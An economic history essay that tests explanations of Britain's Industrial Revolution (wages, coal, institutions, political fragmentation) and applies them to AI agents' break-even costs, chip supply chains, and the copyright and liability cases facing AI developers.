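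The wars against Napoleon allow a better test because they created a shortage of labour that industry didn't cause. In 1809 the British army, militia and navy had about 441,000 men, nearly 15 per cent of the prime-age men in England and Wales, according to Broadstreet's *Where have all the workers gone?*. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) compares places that lost many men with places that lost few. Recruiters might have avoided towns with busy workshops, which would distort the comparison, so the paper uses warships' access to different stretches of coast to isolate differences in naval recruitment unrelated to local industry. Where recruitment made labour scarce, people adopted more labour-saving machines, but not more machines of other kinds.

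This is the strongest evidence that expensive labour causes mechanisation, though it concerns the adoption of machines that already existed. Labour scarcity also had a larger effect where mechanical skills were abundant and someone nearby could build and repair the equipment.

Allen's thesis fits the geography within England less well. Allen estimates that between 1700 and 1760 building labourers earned about three times a bare subsistence income in London, twice in the rest of the south and only one and a half times in the north, yet the cotton industry grew up in the north. A county-by-county study by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda raises the same difficulty. Northern wages were still higher than Italian ones, which were at bare subsistence, so high wages may help explain why Britain mechanised before Italy, but they don't explain why Lancashire did so before London.

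### How long France would have waited

If Allen is right, French spinners didn't buy jennies because their wages were too low relative to the price of a jenny, and such ratios change. By his original formula, a French spinner would have earned a 15 per cent return on a jenny if she had been paid 12.6 sous a day instead of 9, a rise of 40 per cent. (English spinners were already earning 12.5 sous at the exchange rate.) If French wages had grown by 1 per cent a year while the price of a jenny stayed the same, that rise would have taken 34 years.

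Machines also improve. The first jennies had 12 spindles, 24 soon became standard, and by 1790 workshops with much larger jennies had displaced the cottage machines. If wages rise by 1 per cent a year and the cost of an equally productive machine falls by 3 per cent, France reaches the threshold in about eight years. The growth rates are invented, but the direction of the result isn't sensitive to them. Once a machine has been developed, continued improvement makes it worth using at lower and lower wages.

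Allen's explanation therefore makes the Industrial Revolution look fairly convergent, though its timing could have varied. Lower British wages would have delayed the jenny, perhaps by decades, and might have given another country the lead. But any economy with a large textile industry and rising wages would eventually have found spinning machines worth having. The weak point in this argument is that somebody has to produce the first version. France could wait eight years for a cheaper jenny only because people in Lancashire were already making and improving jennies. If wages had been low everywhere, the wait could have been much longer.

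### A break-even wage for AI agents

The same accounting applies to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. Suppose that a firm gives an agent a task, that an employee checks the result, and that the employee does the work by hand if the agent has failed. The agent is worth using when:

cost of the run < hourly wage × (chance of success × hours the task takes a person − hours of checking)

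The bracketed term is the average time the agent saves. Dividing the cost of the run by that time gives the break-even wage, above which using the agent is cheaper than paying a person.

In an invented example, a task takes a skilled worker four hours. Running an agent on it costs $20, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and checking its work takes half an hour. The agent then saves 2.7 hours on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.5), so the break-even wage is $7.41 an hour ($20 ÷ 2.7). The table compares a country where such a worker costs $50 an hour with one where the worker costs $5.

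| Case | Hours saved | Break-even wage | Gain per task at $50 an hour | Gain per task at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2.7 | $7.41 | $115 | −$6.50 |
| Run costs $10 | 2.7 | $3.70 | $125 | $3.50 |
| Agent succeeds 50% of the time | 1.5 | $13.33 | $55 | −$12.50 |
| Agent succeeds 10% of the time | −0.1 | None | −$25 | −$20.50 |

With the starting figures, the low-wage country is in the position of Allen's France, but if the cost of a run halves every year, the agent starts to pay there after about seven months. The full lag between the two countries is longer, because the agent was already worth using in the high-wage country when a run cost $135. Wages differ tenfold, much more than they did between English and French spinners, so the cost has to fall tenfold, to $13.50, before the agent pays in both countries. That takes about 3.3 years if the cost halves every year,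 but would take about 76 years if it fell by 3 per cent a year, as in the French example. How much wages affect the timing of automation therefore depends mainly on how fast the machine is getting cheaper.

The last row of the table shows a limit to Allen's explanation. When the agent fails nine times out of ten, checking its work takes more time than it saves, so higher wages only make the loss bigger. Wages determine where people use an agent only once it is reliable enough to save time, and making it that reliable depends on research. The time saved also depends on the length of the tasks the agent can finish. If checking still takes half an hour and the success rate stays the same, an eight-hour task saves 5.9 hours, compared with 2.7 for a four-hour task.

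AI also differs from the jenny in how people buy it. A cottage spinner needed half a year's full-time earnings to buy her own machine. A firm can rent an AI agent for one task and stop if the results are poor, so it needs much less capital and confidence to try one. Developers and data-centre owners make the heavy investment, and they must spend before they know what customers will pay.

Those developers can sell across borders, which weakens the link Allen drew between local wages and local invention. He argued that nobody in France would develop a jenny because nobody in France would use one. A developer in a low-wage country today can build an agent for customers in high-wage countries, so the reward for inventing it depends on the wages it could save worldwide. Low wages at home may slow a country's use of AI without giving its developers any reason to stop.

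### How large a tax would have to be

If the factor-price explanation is right, a government could in principle steer automation by changing the relative price of people and machines, but the change would have had to be large in the case of the spinning jenny. On Allen's original figures, Parliament would have needed to tax a jenny that cost 840d by about 830d, nearly doubling its price, to lower the English return to 15 per cent. To raise the French return to 15 per cent, the state would have had to pay about 43 per cent of the price.

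A smaller tax would have been enough earlier. Allen estimates that a jenny would have returned 20 per cent in 1700. If it lasted ten years, a purchase tax of about 20 per cent would have cut that return to 15 per cent. By mid-century, reaching 15 per cent would have required a tax of about 76 per cent. But the jenny did not yet exist in 1700, and no minister could have known that it was coming.

In the AI example, making the agent unprofitable at a wage of $50 an hour would require adding $115 to a run that costs $20, a tax of 575 per cent. Once the run costs $10, the tax must be 1,250 per cent. A fixed tax per task would need less adjustment, because it never has to exceed the value of the time saved, here $135. Subsidising wages instead would mean paying about 85 per cent of the worker's cost. In the low-wage country, a subsidy of only $6.50 per run, about a third of the price, would make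 the agent worth using.

A tax of ordinary size would protect only jobs near the break-even wage. For example, a 50 per cent tax on the run raises that wage from $7.41 to $11.11, which protects the jobs that pay between those two figures but leaves better-paid ones exposed to automation.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, enters the same calculation, but its effect depends on how often agents cause damage. If one run in a thousand does, the average payment would have to exceed $115,000 per incident before a firm paying $50 an hour stopped using the agent. Unlike a flat tax, liability falls in proportion to the accident rate, which developers can reduce, so large awards are more likely to change how companies build and use agents than whether they do.

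These calculations concern whether an agent is used, and it is harder for a tax to stop one from being invented. Suppose that an agent costs $10 billion to develop and that the developer keeps $10 from each run, so it must sell a billion runs to recover its money. If a country with a tenth of world demand taxes the agent out of its market, the developer loses a tenth of its sales. That stops the project only if the developer expected to sell fewer than about 1.1 billion runs without the tax. A developer that expected to sell more would go ahead and sell to other countries, unless the countries with most of the demand imposed the tax together.

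## The coal test: does the takeoff need an input that few possess?

Allen's calculations take Britain's cheap coal as given. Wrigley and Pomeranz think that without it British growth would have run into limits, however profitable machines were. The research that tests their claim gives some guide to how much AI's development can depend on a scarce input, such as advanced chips.

### Coal in place of land

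Wrigley's argument rests on the amount of energy that land can yield. His VoxEU column gives estimates of the energy that people in England and Wales used each year, counting food and fodder as well as fuel:

| Years | Coal (terajoules a year) | All energy (terajoules a year) | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 6,930 | 65,130 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 84,000 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 140,810 | 230,850 | 61% |
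| 1800–09 | 408,680 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,689,100 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

Wrigley calculated that England would have needed 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of its area, to get as much energy from wood as its coal miners supplied in 1800. Land would also have limited iron production. The Economics Observatory reports an estimate that if woodland for charcoal had covered half of Britain, ironmasters could have made at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. By 1850 they were making 2.5 million.

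The table also suggests that coal alone can't explain the date of the takeoff. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, and its use per head doubled about every fifty years for three centuries, without a jump around the time of the spinning jenny. According to Campop (2025), a Cambridge group that studies population history, coal gained ground after the reign of Charles II mainly because the regions that already burned it were growing faster than the rest. One attraction of those regions was cheap heating for spinners and weavers who sat at home all day, and Adam Smith pointed out that cheap coal helped their industries grow.

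Pomeranz put more weight on where the coal was. Britain's coal was near its cities and coast, while China's largest deposits were in the north and north-west, hundreds of miles overland from the Yangzi Delta.

### Flooded mines and the steam engine

At first, coal supplied only heat, and people and animals still did nearly all the mechanical work. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley therefore dates the completion of the Industrial Revolution to the mid-nineteenth century, by which time steam engines had become the main source of mechanical energy.

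The first steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth running almost nowhere except at coal mines. Flooding had limited British mines to a depth of about 50 metres. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump the water out. It could burn small coal that was not worth carting away, and this fuel was almost free at the pithead, so the waste hardly mattered. Because mines bought these inefficient engines, engineers had more than fifty years to improve them before Watt patented his separate condenser. Better engines let miners dig deeper. Steam supplied 35,000 of the 170,000 horsepower installed in Britain in 1800, and 2.06 million of 2.3 million in 1870.

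Pomeranz thinks that China lacked this stepping stone because its mines tended to fill with gas rather than water. In a review of Pomeranz's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that the difference was decisive and suggests that steam-powered ventilation might have solved the problem if someone had thought of it. A fan at a Chinese pithead would have had the same free fuel as Newcomen's pump. If ventilation would have worked, China was missing the idea as much as the right kind of mine. Gregory Clark objects more broadly in *Coal Is the Wrong Materialism* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that coal can't explain why people began to innovate faster.

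### What coal owners expected

Clark and his colleague David Jacks tested how important coal was. British coal output soared while the price at the pithead barely rose, and two opposite explanations fit that fact. Miners may always have been able to reach plenty of coal at much the same cost, and dug more when demand grew. In that case, output could have expanded much earlier. Or each new seam may have been harder to work, with only better technology keeping the price down, in which case output could not have expanded until technology improved.

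To tell the two apart, Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, looked at what mine operators paid to landowners. They collected more than 200 leases from the coalfields of north-east England. A landowner can lease his coal now or leave it in the ground, and he does better by waiting if:

expected rent next year > rent this year × (1 + r)

The rent is the price of a ton of coal minus the cost of mining it, and r is the return on other investments, here 4.5 per cent. An owner whose seam costs 4.5 shillings a ton to mine might expect coal to sell for 20 shillings in forty years, because miners will by then be working much more difficult seams. His rent would then be 15.5 shillings a ton. That is worth about 2.7 shillings today, so he should refuse any lease that pays less.

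Clark and Jacks ran a fuller version of this calculation, in which mining costs rose four- or fivefold within forty years. On that assumption, landowners in the 1740s would have charged 3.5 shillings a ton, or 42 per cent of the pithead price. Rents in the leases averaged only about 10 per cent, and the highest were below 30 per cent. A cartel of coal owners also paid £300 a year to keep one colliery near the Tyne shut from 1734 to 1776. It would not have needed to pay if the owner had expected to profit by waiting.

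They concluded that the expansion in coal output could have come at any time before 1760. Output grew because there were more customers with more money, ironmasters learned to use coal, and shipping costs and taxes fell. The real price of coal nearly halved in London between the 1740s and the 1860s, but rose slightly at the pithead.

I think "at any time" goes too far. The leases begin in the 1730s, about twenty years after Newcomen's engine, so they can't show that miners could have dug as deep without it. Landowners who expected pumps to keep improving would also have accepted low rents, even if deeper seams were much harder to work with the pumps of the day. Still, the leases show that people with money at stake foresaw no shortage.

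### Britain without its coal

Clark and Jacks then estimated what Britain would have lost in several imagined cases:

| Imagined case | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Miners' productivity stops rising | 0.2% of output in the 1860s |
| The coal lies in Ireland or the Netherlands: lost rents | 0.1–0.2% of national income |
| The coal lies abroad: cost of shipping all of it by sea | About 3.9% of GDP |
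| Europe has no coal: households burn imported wood | At most about 2% of GDP in the 1860s |
| Europe has no coal: industry also uses as much energy as before | At least another 4% of GDP |

By comparison, they calculate that output per head in the 1860s would have been at least 23 per cent lower without the changes in textiles. Shipping all coal by sea would have been affordable because a fifth to a third of it was already shipped by sea, and the Dutch could buy Tyne coal for little more than people in southern England paid.

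The last two cases are much less certain. Heating homes with English wood in the 1860s would have required 25 million acres of managed woodland, nearly as much as all of England's farmland. Clark and Jacks assume that forests around the Baltic and in Canada would have supplied the wood instead, and that England would have imported iron rather than made it. They call this conclusion only "an interesting suggestion". In the published 2007 version, they add that the textile revolution would have been well under way by the 1820s and 1830s, before energy became a serious constraint. That is compatible with Wrigley's view that growth would eventually have stalled.

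Other sceptics point to how little manufacturers spent on fuel. Joel Mokyr found that coal cost 100 to 150 per cent more in Ireland than in Britain, but that outside metalworking fuel made up at most 4 per cent of costs. The higher price added only about 6 per cent to an Irish manufacturer's costs, and lower Irish wages should have more than made up for it. But a small share of costs may mean only that an input is cheap. The historian Theo Balderston pointed out that in the 1870s and 1880s the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton. Mokyr's calculation covers roughly a doubling in price, but not a case in which manufacturers can't get enough coal at any price they could pay.

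### Cities near coalfields

The other main study reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, compared the growth of 2,180 European cities between 1300 and 1900. Their method, set out in a working paper of the same title by Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), amounts to estimating β in this equation:

ln(population) = city effect + year effect + β × ln(nearness to coal) × After + controls

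The variable After is 1 for years after 1750 and 0 before. The city effect absorbs whatever always made London bigger than Leeds, and the year effect absorbs growth that all cities shared. The remaining variation shows whether cities near coal grew faster than others once people had coal-burning machines and furnaces. The controls include changing national borders, distance from the Atlantic and how well potatoes grew nearby. Since people may have opened mines because a city was growing, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used distance to rock from the Carboniferous period, which often contains coal and which no city could have influenced.

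Nearness to coal made no difference before 1750 but made a large difference afterwards. Outside the United Kingdom, the effect came later, as British techniques spread.

The working paper attributes about 60 per cent of the growth of Europe's cities between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technology. I put less weight on this figure than on the pattern. The method counts a family's move from a town without coal to a town with it as growth due to coal, even though the move added nobody to Europe's total urban population. The formula also assumes that coal's effect falls to zero only at 10,000 km, much farther than any European city was from a coalfield. For a city 100 km from coal, changing that distance to 1,000 km would halve the estimated effect.

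### Location without occurrence

The two studies can be reconciled because an input can determine where something happens without determining whether it happens. Saving a few per cent on costs is enough to make a manufacturer choose one valley over another, especially when competitors are making the same choice, but losing that saving everywhere would have made the whole economy only a few per cent poorer. Fernihough and O'Rourke themselves say that coal was not a sufficient cause of the Industrial Revolution, and that technological progress was the underlying force.

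Later industrializers fit this reading. *Coal and Sugar* (Nielsen 2021) reports that the Czech districts nearest to coal mines adopted steam engines fastest, particularly for refining sugar. Denmark had almost no coal of its own, yet it industrialized with coal-burning machines because it could import the fuel cheaply by ship and no place there is far from the sea. Users also learned to manage with less coal. Czech refiners burned 13 kg per kilogram of sugar in 1841 and under 4 kg by 1866.

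Coal therefore had a large influence on where British industry grew and some influence on which country led. I think the takeoff would still have started if the coal had been in Ireland. Neither study can show whether it could have continued for a century in a Europe with no coal at all, but Wrigley's arithmetic about land is a good reason to think that growth would have been much slower.

### Four inputs to frontier AI

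Developers train and run frontier models on specialized chips, with thousands housed in each data centre. The inputs most likely to play the role of coal are the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, the factories that make the chips, the fast memory that sits beside each processor, and electricity. The waiting times in this table are rough.

| Input | Main suppliers | Concentration | Wait for a new source |
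|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One firm | Ten years or more |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung and Intel behind | One firm makes most AI chips | About four years for TSMC, longer for a newcomer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three firms make nearly all of it | Several years |
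| Electricity | Thousands of power companies | Low worldwide, but some areas are short | Months to several years |

TSMC's expansion gives a lower limit on the time needed to bring a new chip factory into production. The company began building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024, although it already had the process, the customers and the right to buy any machine it wanted. A newcomer also has to learn the process. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced a processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 using what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process, about five years after TSMC began making chips of that class. SMIC also makes Huawei's AI chips. TSMC has advanced several generations since 2018, so SMIC can improve steadily and still remain years behind.

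High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips, so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If a country could make good processors but not this memory, its AI chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the main Chinese maker of computer memory, is trying to join the three established suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

Electricity is physically the most like coal of the four inputs, but it is the least concentrated, and developers can get it in several ways. A new grid connection can take years. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided much of that wait by running gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis. Power shortages are therefore more likely to delay data centres or change where they are built than to stop them.

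More electricity can also partly make up for inferior chips. A developer whose chips do a third as much work per unit of energy can do the same work with three times the electricity, if it has enough chips and can afford the bill. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it's in a better position than most to do this.

### China's lithography machines in 2026

A lithography machine projects light through a pattern onto coated silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Most machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion machines, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength about fourteen times shorter, and chipmakers rely on them for the most advanced processors. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so Chinese factories have to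 get finer lines from immersion DUV machines by printing each layer in several passes, which is slow and expensive.

In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai began mass-producing immersion machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), relying on two unnamed people quoted by The Information, says the first were due that year at the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. A month earlier, forecasters at the AI Futures Project had expected China to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. They put ASML's share of the immersion machine market at 98.7 per cent.

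The news doesn't refute the forecast, because a first delivery is a long way from commercial scale. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the step as one towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's target at five DUV machines a year, against ASML's 130. If output doubled every year, it would take five years to pass ASML's current figure, and the machines would still have to prove reliable for customers. That would be early in the 2030s, so the forecast isn't absurd, though it may prove somewhat too slow.

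China is much further behind in EUV. James reports that a Chinese prototype had not made any chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype of the light source alone. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production and says its power and stability still need work. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use its machines in volume. It took about five years to reach that from roughly 10 watts, so Langdao's schedule is conceivable for the light source.

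A whole machine also needs extraordinarily smooth mirrors, and stages that position the silicon to within a few atoms' width. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. He says China announced a DUV machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

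ASML's own history supports a wait of about that length. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the method works and roughly how, but they have to do without many of the foreign suppliers that ASML relied on.

### A deposit and a factory

Computing power matters more to an AI developer than coal did to most British manufacturers. Suppose computing power makes up half of a developer's costs, and developers in a country cut off from the best chips pay two and a half times as much for it. Their total costs would be 75 per cent higher, compared with the 6 per cent that expensive coal added in Ireland. In this respect AI is less like spinning than like ironmaking, where even the sceptics agree that coal mattered.

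Distance matters far less for chips than for coal. Carrying a ton of coal to London and paying the taxes on it cost more than mining it, so people who lived near the mines had a lasting advantage. An AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars and fits in a small box, so a developer almost anywhere can use Taiwanese chips at close to the Taiwanese price, as long as governments allow the sale. Those who control the supply of chips have an advantage because they can refuse to sell.

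The comparison fails because coal and advanced chipmaking are scarce for different reasons. A country either has coal underground or doesn't, and no amount of effort can put it there. ASML and TSMC built their positions by spending decades learning to do something difficult, which others can learn too. If war or an earthquake closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, every leading developer would run short of new chips at once. In the earlier example, this would be closer to halving the rates of all five developers than to removing one of them. But Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad would still be working, existing chips would keep running, and other firms would have a strong incentive to build more capacity. The loss would probably delay transformative AI by several years but not prevent it.

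A country that is refused the best machines can also reduce its need for them by finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, as Czech sugar refiners came to need less coal. The refusal gives the country's own chipmakers a protected market, because their customers can no longer buy the better foreign product. If Britain had stopped selling coal to Denmark, the Danes could not have developed a coal industry in response, because they had no coal to mine.

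## The institutions test: do laws and competition between states decide?

Cheap fuel and expensive labour give people a reason to build machines only if they expect to keep some of the proceeds. Economists who stress institutions think Britons had more reason than most to expect this, but they disagree about why. Some credit the law, because after 1688 English rulers could no longer take what they liked. Others credit Europe's division into many states, which let inventors and lenders leave a ruler who mistreated them for another. If the law was decisive, the takeoff depended on a political settlement that might have failed, whereas no single government could have prevented the takeoff if Europe's division was decisive.

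### Lending to kings

A king can refuse to repay a loan, and his lenders can punish him only by refusing to lend to him again. North and Weingast (1989) point out in *Constitutions and Commitment* that this threat is weakest when the king most needs money, because a king who may lose his throne in this year's war cares little about his credit in ten years.

The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England spent more than they received and sold Crown lands to cover the gap, which reduced their income. They also forced rich subjects to lend. James I raised £111,891 this way in 1604–5, nominally for a year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne to William of Orange. From then on the Crown could not change the terms of its agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lose. Within nine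 years government borrowing had risen more than tenfold, and North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to believe the state's promises. They think private property became safer at the same time.

Higher taxes could also explain the borrowing. According to Gregory Clark's draft chapter *Institutions*, government spending averaged 2.2 per cent of national income between 1600 and 1688 and soon afterwards exceeded 10 per cent. A state that collects several times as much tax can carry far more debt even if nobody trusts it more than before. North and Weingast could fairly answer that Parliament would not have voted such taxes for a king it didn't control. Still, the rapid growth of government debt is little evidence of whether mill owners felt safer.

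Acemoglu and colleagues explain why only some countries acquired these checks on royal power. Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain all traded across the Atlantic, and the share of their people living in towns rose from 10.1 per cent in 1500 to 24.5 per cent in 1850. In the rest of western Europe it rose only from 11.4 to 17 per cent. The profits from Atlantic trade were too small to pay for an industrial revolution, but they were large enough to let merchants in England and the Netherlands tighten existing limits on their rulers. In Spain and Portugal, the Crown controlled the trade and kept most of the early gains. Venice and Genoa had no absolute monarch, but they lacked easy access to the Atlantic.

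How contingent the takeoff looks depends on which of these accounts is right. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, argues that the Glorious Revolution succeeded because James II's pro-Catholic policies drove away the Tories, who had kept his family in power. A more tactful king might have kept their support and, if the Industrial Revolution depended on the events of 1688, might have delayed it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' account, less depends on James's character, because Atlantic merchants would have kept getting richer under him.

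### Secure property without growth

Clark objects that England had good institutions centuries before it had growth. He compares England in 1300 with England in 2000 on twelve criteria that the World Bank might apply to a poor country today. Medieval England does better on five, including low taxes, stable money and little public debt, and equally well on another five, including secure property. Land prices support the claim that property was secure. They hardly moved in England between 1200 and 1349, whereas land near Ghent lost more than four-fifths of its value during the fighting of the 1580s. Despite these institutions, English technology made almost no progress between 1200 and 1500.

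The scorecard is a little slanted, because it counts the absence of a welfare state as a virtue. But the point about property is hard to dismiss. Another problem with the dates is that seventy years separate the Glorious Revolution from the first great textile inventions.

Britain had a large government. *The origins of the Great Divergence*, a review of Peer Vries's book *Escaping Poverty*, summarizes his description of Britain as a heavily taxed, protectionist state with an enormous navy and debts. Qing China, with its low taxes and well-integrated markets, came closer to what Adam Smith recommended. According to Clark's figures, taxes took about 14 per cent of English income between 1689 and 1800, compared with about 8 per cent in China around 1750.

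One reply to Clark is that English property was secure but too rigid. *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain* (Bogart and Richardson 2010) describes how families tied up their estates for future heirs. At their peak, these arrangements covered between a quarter and three-quarters of England's land. A landowner who found ore under his fields might be unable to mine it, because his heirs could sue him for using up their inheritance. Parliament could release him from these restrictions with a private act. Other acts broke up commonly held farmland, or created trusts that built roads, charged tolls and could force a landowner to sell land at a price set by a commission.

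Bogart and Richardson tested whether Parliament passed these acts when people wanted them or only when it suited politicians. The number of acts rose when trade grew and borrowing was cheap, and fell when conditions worsened. They compared these acts with others that went through the same procedure but did not affect property. Because the new roads might have affected trade, they also used tree rings, which record good and bad growing seasons that Parliament could not affect. They conclude that Parliament responded to demand, but say only that this may have sped up economic growth.

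Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, offers an explanation for the seventy years. The revolution pulled England into a long series of wars with France, which the state could pay for only by building a modern financial system, including the Bank of England in 1694. Banks and a market in debt then gave landowners a reason to want land they could mortgage, and reform of landed property sped up in the 1750s. Hodgson calls this a hypothesis because few figures survive on how much land people mortgaged to finance industry.

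In these replies, Parliament matters for what it did, whereas North and Weingast credit it with what it stopped the king from doing. That fits the dates better, but an active legislature can also do harm. In 1721 Parliament banned most printed cotton cloth to protect wool and silk, and lifted the ban only in 1774. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, conclude that parliaments of wealthy people have not always favoured growth. Secure property may have been necessary for the Industrial Revolution, but England had it long beforehand, so it can't have been what was missing.

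### Paying inventors

Clark puts a question mark against medieval England for one criterion that matters here, rewards for creating knowledge. The economist Charles Jones made that the main institution in a model of the whole of human history. Jones (2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, starts from the idea that more people produce more ideas, and more ideas allow the land to feed more people. In simplified form:

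new ideas per year = δ × (π × N)^λ × A^φ

N is the population and A is the stock of existing ideas. The institutional term is π, the share of output that goes to inventors. Because people move to the work that pays more, π is also the share of people who look for ideas. The other symbols set how productive the search is (δ), how much that productivity falls when many people search at once (λ), and how much existing ideas help people find new ones (φ).

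For thousands of years, population growth absorbs almost every gain, so living standards barely change. But each generation is a little larger and finds ideas a little faster, as long as the extra people outweigh any increase in the difficulty of finding them. Eventually ideas arrive faster than population growth can absorb the gains. Incomes rise, richer parents have fewer children, and output per head keeps rising.

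Some round numbers, not Jones's own, illustrate the role of π, the share of output that inventors receive. If λ and φ are both 1 and population grows in step with ideas, the time left until takeoff is inversely proportional to π. Suppose the wait is 1,000 years when inventors receive 1 per cent of output. At 2 per cent it is 500 years, and at half a per cent it is 2,000. The takeoff eventually comes unless inventors receive nothing.

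Jones's full model leads to a similar conclusion. Growth eventually takes off, but more than 300 years later without the twentieth-century improvement in institutions. He calls the rise in inventors' share the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth.

We can learn less about Lancashire from that finding than it seems. Jones uses "industrial revolution" to mean the world's whole transition from stagnation to rapid growth, and an improvement made in the twentieth century can't have caused the invention of the spinning jenny. The model also treats institutions very crudely. A single number represents patents, property law and everything else that rewards invention anywhere in the world, and Jones sets it outside the model, so the model can't explain why it changed. The eventual takeoff follows from the assumption that larger populations find ideas faster, which historical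 evidence suggests but can't prove.

The careers of Britain's inventors are hard to reconcile with the view that high rewards started growth. John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving, in 1733, and went to France in 1747 after failing to make English weavers pay for it. Hargreaves earned little from the spinning jenny. Richard Arkwright became very rich, but mainly by running mills, and a court annulled his most important patent in 1785. Clark thinks efficiency growth sped up before the incentives to innovate had improved much, so rewards may have done more to sustain growth than to start it.

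### A continent without an emperor

When Kay left for France, the French government gave him money. Such escapes were possible because Europe had many rulers. Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome*, calculates that Rome ruled over 80 per cent of Europe's people at its height, and that no later European power ever ruled more than about 20 per cent. China, by contrast, kept returning to a single empire. Scheidel considers this difference the most important precondition for modern growth.

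New machines could survive in Europe without enlightened governments if there were enough separate ones. Suppose that any ruler has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a new machine. Under one emperor, that is the chance that the machine fails. With ten independent rulers, the chance that all of them suppress it is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, and with twenty it is about 1 per cent.

Competition can also make each ruler or guild less inclined to refuse new technology. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2020), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, apply this to craft guilds, the associations of skilled workers that controlled many urban trades. Suppose a machine would cut guild members' income by a quarter. If the guild bans it and no other town can reach their customers, the members lose nothing. But if a neighbouring town adopts the machine and takes half of their customers, the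 ban costs them more than the machine would. On this theory, the size of the market matters less than how closely towns compete. With historical data on that competition, the paper's model reproduced both England's early industrialization and China's late one.

Scheidel goes further than most historians in asking whether Europe's division was an accident. He examines seven occasions when an empire might have reunited the continent, from the East Roman campaigns of the sixth century to Napoleon, and finds none where a small change in events would have been enough. Geography was one deeper reason. China lay open to the Eurasian steppe, whose horsemen helped drive the building of large empires, while western Europe was mostly out of their reach. If he is right, the division that made the takeoff possible was not contingent, and nobody could have steered it.

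The timing problem is worse for division than for secure property, because Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before it industrialized. Division also can't explain why Britain industrialized before France. And China under the Northern Song had the most productive economy of its day while largely united, though it faced powerful rivals on its northern border. Scheidel says that every leading explanation of the divergence depends on the absence of empire. He may be right, but a precondition shared by every theory does little to help us choose between them. Division is most convincing as an explanation of why nobody stopped the Industrial Revolution once it had begun.

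### What AI developers get to keep

Developers of frontier AI spend huge sums before they know what they will earn, so they resemble Jones's inventors and, to some extent, the Stuarts' lenders. Courts can reduce the developers' reward by making them pay for training material or for harm their models cause.

American courts haven't settled whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' use of books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without consent, though one of them warned that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books in a settlement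 that received final approval in July 2026. The Rio Times lists these cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

The settlement works out at about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. At that rate, ten million books would have cost developers $30 billion. This is about 4 per cent of the $740 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). A small company couldn't pay that much, so expensive copyright would leave the technology with fewer companies. A court order to stop using a model would be a much more serious threat than a bill, because a single author who refused to sell could then hold up the whole project. Parliament dealt with that problem on the turnpikes by making landowners sell at a fair price.

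Japan is a rough test of how much copyright law matters. In 2018 it changed its law to allow most copying for data analysis, which gave its developers more legal certainty than American developers have, but Japan has not led in frontier models.

Liability cases are also increasing. Eight American states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. The eight states allege that the company presented the chatbot as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press also counts more than a dozen private suits (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These complaints concern how a product affects its users, and a company can address many of them by changing the product.

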